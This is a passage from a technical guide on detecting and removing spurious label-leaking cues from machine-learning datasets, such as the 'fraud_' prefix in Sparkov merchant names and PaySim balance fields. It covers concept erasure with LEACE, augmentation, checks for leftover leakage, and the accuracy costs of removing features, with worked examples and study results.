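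A milder option is to drop only near-copies. García-Méndez and colleagues did this to shrink their training set, leaving out any description more than 85% similar to an earlier one in the same category. Such a filter reduces how often a template appears in the class it dominates, but keeps its appearances in other classes.

If the engineer can insert and delete the cue freely, adding cases is often better than dropping them. Suppose each of the 1,000 emails appears in the training set twice, once with the hotline's line and once without. The line then occurs in 500 urgent and 500 routine emails, and the engineer has lost no text. The engineer should make the copies after splitting the data, so that no email is in both the training and the test set. As with perturbation tests, the method doesn't suit words like "not".

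These changes don't affect a pretrained model that never trains on the data. The nearest equivalent is to include examples in the prompt of legitimate transactions with "fraud_" in their merchant names. Ma and colleagues' tests of misleading column names suggest that a handful of examples may not be enough.

### Erasing a concept from a model's internal representation

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and bases its prediction on this list. If the cue is hard to edit out of the input, as with a medical device in an X-ray, an engineer with access to the model's internals can try to remove it from the representation.

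*LEACE* (2023) neutralises a cue for linear classifiers, which multiply each number in a representation by a fixed weight and add up the results. It proves that no linear classifier can use the representation to predict the cue better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average representation is the same with the cue as without it. "Better" means a lower average penalty under any convex loss, such as those usually used to train linear classifiers. The "if" part follows from Jensen's inequality: a classifier's average penalty on a group is at least the penalty for giving every member the group's average score. A linear classifier's average score depends only on the group's average representation, so if both groups have the same average representation, the classifier can do no better than giving every record the same score.

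The method makes the averages equal with this formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is a record's representation and μ is the average over all records. W whitens the data, rescaling them so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P keeps only the part that is correlated with the cue, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from x. Of all the linear edits that make the averages equal, this one has the smallest mean squared change.

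If the cue is either present or absent, the formula simplifies to:

r(x) = x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

where d is the difference between the two groups' averages and Σ is the covariance matrix. Suppose representations have two numbers, already uncorrelated and with a variance of 1. Records with the cue average (0.6, 0.3), and the equally common records without it average (−0.6, −0.3), so d is (1.2, 0.6) and μ is (0, 0). For a record at (1, 1), the fraction is 1.8 / 1.8 = 1, so the record moves to (−0.2, 0.4). Both group averages move to (0, 0).

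Some models can still detect the cue when the two groups have equal averages. For example, a number might always be 0 without the cue, and −1 or +1 equally often with it. Both groups average zero, but a model that can use the number's absolute value will separate them perfectly. The method also needs examples with and without the cue. If every Sparkov name has the prefix, the engineer would have to create the second group by removing it.

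*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat one. The paper's concern was privacy, because the tube reveals a patient's treatment, but the tube is also a known shortcut for pneumothorax classifiers. A pneumothorax was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The table gives AUCs for patients whose images were not used to train the eraser or the classifiers.

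| What the classifier predicts | Original | LEACE | Separate erasure by diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

A linear classifier for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE. LEACE's formula guarantees that score on this data, so it was not evidence that the tube information had been removed. Other classifiers still detected the tube well on new patients, and the linear classifier for pneumothorax had become much worse.

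The damage came from forcing the averages to be equal across all images. Most images with a tube show a pneumothorax and most others don't, so a good pneumothorax score should be higher on average for images with a tube. LEACE makes this impossible for linear classifiers. After erasure, the linear classifier was worse at recognising a pneumothorax in patients with a tube than in patients without one.

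The version by He and colleagues equalises the averages separately among images with a pneumothorax and among images without one. This recovered most of the linear classifier's performance and left the tube about as detectable within each diagnosis as LEACE did. Equalising separately matters less when the cue and the label are only weakly associated. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly associated, the benefit was not statistically significant after the study's correction.

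A cruder correction subtracted the average difference between X-rays with and without a tube, including the part due to the diagnosis. This made the tube easier to detect among images with the same diagnosis, raising a neural network's AUC by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the model that had produced the representations.

### The order of work

As with oversampling, the engineer should split the data first and learn any data-dependent rule from the training part alone. This applies to a list of words to delete because they predict the label, the weights for reweighting and the matrices in LEACE. Stripping "fraud_" is a fixed rule, so it gives the same result before or after the split.

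*Unsupervised Quantum Anomaly Detection on Noisy Quantum Processors* includes each merchant's fraud rate, a typical data-dependent rule, among its fields for Sparkov. Suppose a merchant has one fraud among ten training transactions and four among five test transactions. Its fraud rate is 10% in the training data but 33% in the complete data. A classifier given the 33% rate would have information about the test labels.

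Changes to individual records, such as deleting a string or assigning a code, should be made with the same script in the training, test and deployment data. Otherwise the model may receive a kind of text in deployment that was absent from its training data. Dropping records, reweighting them and adding counterexamples all depend on the label, which is unknown in deployment, so these methods should be applied only to the training data. The test set should keep its natural mix of cases.

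Cleaning only the test set measures how an already trained classifier performs without the cue. To fix a classifier that learned from the dataset, the engineer also has to clean the training data and retrain. Retraining may recover part of the lost score, as it did for Watson and colleagues' tribunal model.

Cleaning the input can immediately change a pretrained model's answers. Whether to clean the test set depends on what the model will read in use. Real merchants' names don't have Sparkov's "fraud_" prefix, so a test without it is more realistic. But if the bank's software added the prefix to live records, a clean test would be misleading unless the bank also removed it before the model read those records. Any labelled examples in the prompt need the same cleaning as the case the model has to judge.

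The engineer should keep a read-only copy of the raw data where the model can't reach it. A system that writes its own database queries might otherwise find the original names. The engineer should also log each rule, the reason for it, the code version, the counts before and after, and which records changed.

### Checking that the cue has gone

The main check also depends on the log. An engineer uses it to mark which records originally had the cue, then trains a classifier to predict this from the cleaned records. If the classifier succeeds, something left in the records still indicates whether the cue was there. He and colleagues fitted the eraser on one group of patients, trained classifiers to detect the tube on a second group and tested them on a third. They used both a linear classifier and a neural network. Both precautions matter because their linear check on the fitting data would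 have made the erasure look complete.

The label complicates this check. The hotline's line appeared in 90% of urgent emails and 10% of routine ones, so anyone who can recognise an urgent email can often guess whether it had the line. He and colleagues give the AUC that the label alone provides:

AUC = 0.5 + |P(label | cue) − P(label | no cue)| / 2

For the emails this is 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.9. The score on the complete archive can therefore be high even if the cue has been perfectly removed, and a score below this level doesn't prove removal. In the X-ray study, the diagnosis alone gave an AUC of 0.886 for the tube. The best classifier on the erased data reached only 0.804, yet it could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

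The engineer should therefore run the check separately within each class. If the classifier can still predict from the text of urgent emails which ones had the hotline's line, the engineer should find out how. It may be using the hotline's email address, which is a proxy, or reports of outages, which are more common from hotline callers and are legitimate evidence. The result will be uncertain if one class has few cases with the cue. In the X-ray study, each test group had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax.

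This check can't work for a string that was in every record, because no record lacks it. For the merchant names, the engineer has to search again for label words and repeat the perturbation test, comparing the cleaned names with versions that have "fraud_" or a neutral prefix added. If adding "fraud_" still changes the model's output, the cleaning step has to stay in place in deployment, though this doesn't mean the cleaning was faulty.

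After a classifier is retrained on the cleaned data, changing the old cue should affect its predictions no more than a random edit does. The engineer should also repeat the single-field screens and partial-input baselines, because cleaning can create new patterns and the retrained classifier may rely on a different cue.

### Preventing the cue at the source

The best protection is to keep the label hidden from whoever writes a field. *Behavior-Grounded Semantic Enrichment for Financial Fraud Modeling and Reasoning* (September 2026) applies part of this idea to invented merchant names. It adds readable details to 77,881 anonymous payments involving 886 merchants. The software assigns each merchant a business category, then prompts a language model, Qwen3-32B, to generate a name and a description. The prompt includes the category, summaries of the merchant's transactions and customers, and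 the names and concepts already used in that category. Its instructions give the category priority and forbid any information related to risk or the label.

If two merchants get the same name, the engineer uses a second prompt to generate a replacement. The engineer includes only the old name and the description, and instructs the model not to simply add a number or a branch label. This keeps the merchants distinct without giving the model the transaction summary again. A language model can ignore an instruction, so the engineer should still search the finished names for label words.

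The labels could also influence the names indirectly. The payments' timestamps are synthetic, and the software draws the times of fraudulent payments partly from a pattern specific to fraud. The language model reads a summary based partly on the merchant's busiest periods. A merchant with many frauds might seem busiest at midday and get a name that suggests lunch, even though the prompt never mentions fraud.

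Adding the generated descriptions of users and merchants raised the average AUC of 16 fraud detectors from 88.0% to 89.2%. The descriptions may summarise spending behaviour usefully, but some of the gain could come from label information that reached them through the timestamps. Generating the timestamps without the labels, then repeating the later steps, would show how much.

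## What removal costs and when to keep the field

Removing a cue can also remove legitimate information, and it can move errors from one group of cases to another. Sometimes it is better to keep the field and test how the model handles it.

### What the merchant's identity is worth

Some merchants attract more fraud than others, so a merchant's identity can help predict fraud even if the classifier can't interpret its name. *Unsupervised Quantum Anomaly Detection on Noisy Quantum Processors* replaced each Sparkov merchant with its fraud rate. This rate had a correlation of 0.066 with the label, second only to the amount (0.202).

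The fraud rate of the spending category came close, at 0.064. In this simulated dataset, the merchant field may therefore be useful mainly because it indicates the kind of goods sold, and an engineer who dropped the merchant but kept the category might lose little. A real bank could lose much more by doing the same, for example if thieves test stolen cards at a few particular shops.

The paper does not state that the rates came only from training data, and its description suggests that they did not. The researchers calculated the rates first and then drew their training and test samples from the finished dataset, so each test label helped determine a field that the classifier used to predict that label. This direct effect is small for merchants. Sparkov's 800 merchants have about 2,300 transactions each, so one label changes a rate by about 0.04 percentage points. The zip-code rates are riskier.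 The dataset has only about 1,000 cardholders, so many zip codes probably contain just one or two of them, and a rate that covers both years can reveal that thieves will use someone's card later.

The paper reports an F1 of about 0.95 on nearly the whole dataset, but it reports no model without the merchant rate, so the score is no evidence that the rate helps. The score also seems to treat legitimate transactions as the positive class. With the paper's settings, the model should flag about a tenth of all transactions. At a fraud rate of 0.46%, its F1 for fraud could then be no higher than about 0.09, even if it caught every fraud.

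An engineer who wants to use the merchant's fraud rate should calculate it from earlier transactions and confirmed frauds only. Rates for small merchants also need smoothing, for example with this formula:

rate = (past frauds + k × base rate) / (past transactions + k)

The larger k is, the more transactions it takes to move a merchant's rate away from the base rate. With k = 100 and a base rate of 0.52%, a merchant with ten transactions, one of them fraudulent, gets a rate of 1.4% instead of 10%.

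None of this is possible once the merchant field is gone. The table compares dropping the field with stripping only the prefix.

| | Strip "fraud_" | Drop the merchant field |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the prefix | Yes | Yes |
| Lets a classifier learn which merchants attract fraud | Yes | No |
| Shows whether a cardholder has shopped there before | Yes | No |
| Keeps clues about what a shop sells | Yes | No |
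| Removes other misleading words in the names | No | Yes |

For Sparkov, stripping the cue from the merchant names is better than dropping the field, because it keeps everything else. The choice matters less for a language model that gets one record at a time, since it can infer almost nothing from an invented name like Herzog Ltd. Dropping the field makes sense if the names contain too many different cues to clean and the merchant's identity isn't useful to the model.

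To measure what the names contribute, the engineer can compare them with a neutral placeholder rather than with shuffled names, which can themselves hurt performance. For example, when Sheem and colleagues transferred models between American and Korean health surveys, reversing the direction of known relations between variables lowered the score by 0.183, but supplying the correct relations was no better than supplying none (a difference of −0.002). They also found that information looks less valuable when the model can recover it from other inputs, so the merchant's name will seem to contribute less if the category stays in the data.

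Removing a cue lowers performance much more when the classifier depended heavily on it, as it did with the sender's balances in PaySim. After Sharma removed them, the classifier gave 103,165 test transactions, or 8.1% of the total, an inconclusive fraud score between 0.2 and 0.8, and only 184 of those were frauds. That isn't a reason to restore the balances, because a bank could never have achieved the original performance on real payments.

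### Why removal can hurt some groups more than others

Removing a cue can raise the error even if the other fields already contain all the information in it. Khani and Liang (2020) showed this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* for linear regression with fewer training examples than fields, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. They assumed that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, as the usual training method tends to do.

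Adapting one of their examples, suppose the quantity to predict is y = 2a + 2b + 2c, and the spurious field is s = a + 2b − 2c. The only training example has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the model gives a weight of 2 to a and zero to b and c, because the training data contain no information about them. With s, it gives a weight of 1 each to a and s. That fits the example just as well, and the squared weights add up to 2 instead of 4. The two models then differ on new cases:

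| New case | True y | s | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

s happens to be a good substitute for b but a bad one for c. Removing it raises the squared error from 0 to 4 in the first case and lowers it from 16 to 4 in the second. If more than three-quarters of new cases resemble the first, removal makes the model worse on average. Khani and Liang also proved that the association between s and y is not enough to tell whether removing s will raise or lower the error, even if s and y are independent in both the training and the test data.

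The same pattern appeared in small neural networks. One predicted whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing lipstick, and the spurious field recorded whether the person was wearing earrings.

| Group | Share of photos | Accuracy with the field | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
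| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

The one-point fall in overall accuracy hid larger changes within groups. Accuracy rose by 26 points for people wearing earrings but no lipstick, and fell by 11 points for people wearing both earrings and lipstick.

In another test, Khani and Liang replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay", with a placeholder in comments that a classifier had to label as toxic or non-toxic. Among comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points for non-toxic comments but fell by 40 points for toxic ones, so the classifier missed many more of them. Some of the lost accuracy was not worth having, because raters had marked comments such as "username is gay" as toxic.

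These experiments are old, and each used only 500 to 1,000 labelled examples. In a third experiment, on pictures of digits, the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew, so removal should usually reduce accuracy less with a large dataset. Unlabelled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the original lipstick model to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained the model without the earrings field on those labels as well. Its overall accuracy recovered to 83.2%.

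### Removing one cue can expose another

A dataset often contains several cues, and correcting for one can increase errors in cases where another is misleading. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, where the task is to tell city cars from country cars. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), each picture combines a car, a background and another object, and the background matches the type of car in 95% of the 8,000 training pictures.

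*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a linear classifier that calls an email urgent if its points add up to more than zero. An urgent email gets 2 points for its wording, 4 for the hotline's line, and −2.5 for a region code that is more common in routine emails. The total is 3.5, so the classifier is right. If an engineer removes the line from all the data and retrains the classifier, the total falls to −0.5 and the classifier is wrong, because the region code still counts for −2.5 and the line is no longer there to outweigh it.

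The same change helps the emails that were worst off. If a missing line counted as −4, an urgent email with the region code but without the line scored −4.5 points before the change and scores −0.5 after it. Alavi proves that in this simple model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as an engineer neutralises more cues, although accuracy on other groups can fall. The engineer doesn't have to neutralise every cue, as long as the real evidence outweighs all the remaining cues together.

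Alavi then tested this on photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In training, the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time, and a watermark matched it 90% of the time. Randomising the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, and randomising the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. But accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds, to 85.8% with random watermarks, and to 98.2% with both. Randomising one cue therefore did some harm, but it was much better than randomising neither.

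Another of Alavi's experiments, which planted eight cues in pictures of cats and dogs, shows how an audit can miss overlapping cues. Changing one cue at a time rarely changed the predicted label, because the other seven outweighed it. A test based on how often the label changed (the flip rate) found nothing in three of five runs, while a test based on the shift in the model's score found all eight cues. When Alavi neutralised only four of the cues, accuracy fell by 42 points on pictures where only some of the other four were misleading. A low flip rate is weak evidence that a cue is harmless, so an engineer should also measure the shift in log-odds or change several suspected cues together.

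Faulty edits can undo the benefit of removal. When 5% of the pictures with random backgrounds had the wrong type of bird pasted in but kept their original labels, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The equivalent mistake with emails would be rewriting an urgent message so that it sounds routine but keeping its "urgent" label.

Alavi's clearest results come from pictures with planted cues, so the size of the effect may differ for text or bank records. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists how several shortcuts interact in prompted language models as an open question. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that the usual tests after removal mainly confirm that a model avoids the known cue, not that it now relies on relevant evidence. After removing a cue, an engineer should therefore report scores for each combination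 of the known cues and screen the data again.

### Balancing away too much

An engineer who keeps finding cues may be tempted to balance the dataset until nothing simple predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this approach removes either too little or too much. They use a set of four reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
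| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the answer. A model can still memorise the four pairs of words, and it may then label "not very good" as positive because the phrase contains "very good". To balance the pairs as well, an engineer would have to add a copy of each review with the opposite label, and a model could then learn nothing from the dataset about which label is correct. The same is true of longer texts if no combination of words is allowed to predict the label.

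The argument is sound for these two extremes, but most datasets lie between them. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the spurious cues but keep the useful signal. Later evidence, such as Chandak and colleagues' result on the cleaned benchmark GoldenSwag, supports Schwartz and Stanovsky's claim that filtering leaves cues behind. An engineer can avoid both extremes by balancing only the cues that an audit has shown to be unrelated to the task.

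Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that some correlations are knowledge a model needs when the context is incomplete. Someone who asks who the US president is, without naming a year, usually means the current one. A model should know that default and also be able to give a different answer for 2019 or for a television series. Defaults can also become outdated, as the paper's answer, Joe Biden, now has. In fraud detection, a classifier with little other evidence should use the fact that some spending categories have less fraud than others. Balancing the categories would remove that knowledge.

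As an alternative, they suggest relying less on training with large datasets and more on prompting with few or no examples. This avoids learning statistical cues from the training data but leaves semantic cues in place, such as the merchant names containing "fraud".

### When real records contain the cue

A score on cleaned data can be misleading if the model will be used on uncleaned records. *Beyond Row-Level Prediction* (Younes, Ghoorchian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two tests of methods that summarise a whole table as a list of numbers, which software can use to find related or duplicate tables. A method could do well just by matching column names, but the main test kept the names because people who search collections of tables normally have them. A separate test renamed the columns "col_1", "col_2" and so on, and changed nothing else.

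One of their measures was the correlation between how much two samples of a table overlap and how similar their summaries are. Renaming the columns of synthetic tables lowered this correlation from 0.59 to 0.29 for a method that uses only column names and data types. It hardly changed, from 0.54 to 0.55, for a method that also uses the contents of the cells. A company choosing between these methods can rely on the main test if its column names are informative, but the test with renamed columns is more relevant if they are names like "X17".

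Neither test covers names that are present but misleading. Some bank customers will pay companies like Fraud Prevention Services Ltd, or write "cover for stolen bike" in a payment note. Such records are usually too rare to noticeably affect an overall score. Suppose a language model wrongly flags 9% of ordinary legitimate payments and 38% of those with "fraud" in the merchant's name, as in the earlier worked example. If 1,000 of a million legitimate payments have such a name, the word causes 290 extra false alarms. The overall false-alarm rate rises only from 9% to 9.03%, even though payments to those merchants are wrongly flagged about four times as often as others.

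The bank should therefore keep these records in its main test set, in their natural proportion, and build a separate test set for misleading words. This second set can include real records from both classes that contain such words, and copies of ordinary records with the words inserted. The bank should report recall and the false-alarm rate on this set separately, because adding its cases to the main test would make such cases look more common than they are.

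### Comparing with published scores

Changing a dataset also means that new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. A classifier that reached an average precision of 0.80 on PaySim without the sender's balances would improve on Sharma's corrected score of 0.768, but it would seem much worse than the 0.998 from the original data.

The simplest solution is to run one published model and the new model on both the original and the cleaned data. If the new model is better only on the original data, its advantage may come from using the cue more fully. If it is better on the cleaned data, the advantage is more likely to be real. The engineer should also publish the cleaning script and give the cleaned dataset its own name so that nobody confuses the two versions.

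Some changes leave published scores comparable. If an engineer strips "fraud_" from the merchant names in Sparkov, published scores for decision trees remain valid as long as no two names become identical, but scores for language models do not.

### Choosing what to do

The table below assumes that the task is meant to use the field as evidence. If it isn't, the engineer should remove the field however well it predicts the label. "Stable" means the field's relation to the label will hold in deployment. A purely semantic cue has no such relation, so it counts as "no". A prompted model has no training stage, but any examples in the prompt need the same treatment as the test records.

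| Available in use? | Stable? | Model | Purpose | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Trained | Training | Remove the field and its proxies | The classifier would depend on something it will not have |
| No | Either | Trained | Evaluation | Blank the field, and report the original score too | The difference shows how much the field raised the score |
| No | Either | Prompted | Evaluation | Remove the cue from records, field names and examples | The model may react to words it will never meet in use |
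| Yes | Yes | Trained | Training | Keep the field | Removing it would cost accuracy |
| Yes | Yes | Trained | Evaluation | Keep it, and score cases with and without the cue separately | The model may do badly when the cue is absent |
| Yes | Yes | Prompted | Evaluation | Keep it, and try several neutral wordings | The model may give the words more weight than the data justify |
| Yes | No | Trained | Training | Remove or weaken the cue, unless someone can keep the field up to date | What the classifier learns will go out of date |
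| Yes | No | Trained | Evaluation | Keep it, and add a test on a new source or later period | A random split would not reveal the change |
| Yes | No | Prompted | Evaluation | Keep it, and add a separate test for misleading words | A cleaned test would hide a weakness |

The Sparkov prefix won't appear in real use, so an engineer evaluating a prompted language model should strip it and keep the rest of the name. Stripping it is optional for a decision tree, but it protects anyone who later gives the same file to a language model.

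PaySim's balance fields need separate decisions. The sender's and recipient's balances after the payment aren't available when the classifier has to make its prediction, so both should go. The sender's earlier balance would be available, but the simulator probably created its relation to the amount and the label. An engineer should therefore remove it when training on PaySim, while a bank that trains on its own records can keep it. The balances could also lead a prompted model to the wrong label. Someone unfamiliar with the simulator would expect fraud where the balances don't add up, but in PaySim a mismatch points to a legitimate transaction.

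A bank will have a real merchant's history of confirmed fraud when it uses the classifier, but that history changes over time. It should keep the field in a trained classifier only if it can update the fraud rates, and it should test the classifier on payments made after the training period. For a prompted model, the wording of the field matters too. "High-risk merchant" practically gives the model the answer, and "three confirmed frauds" sounds alarming without a comparison. "Three confirmed frauds in 1,200 payments, compared with an average of six" shows that the merchant is safer than average.
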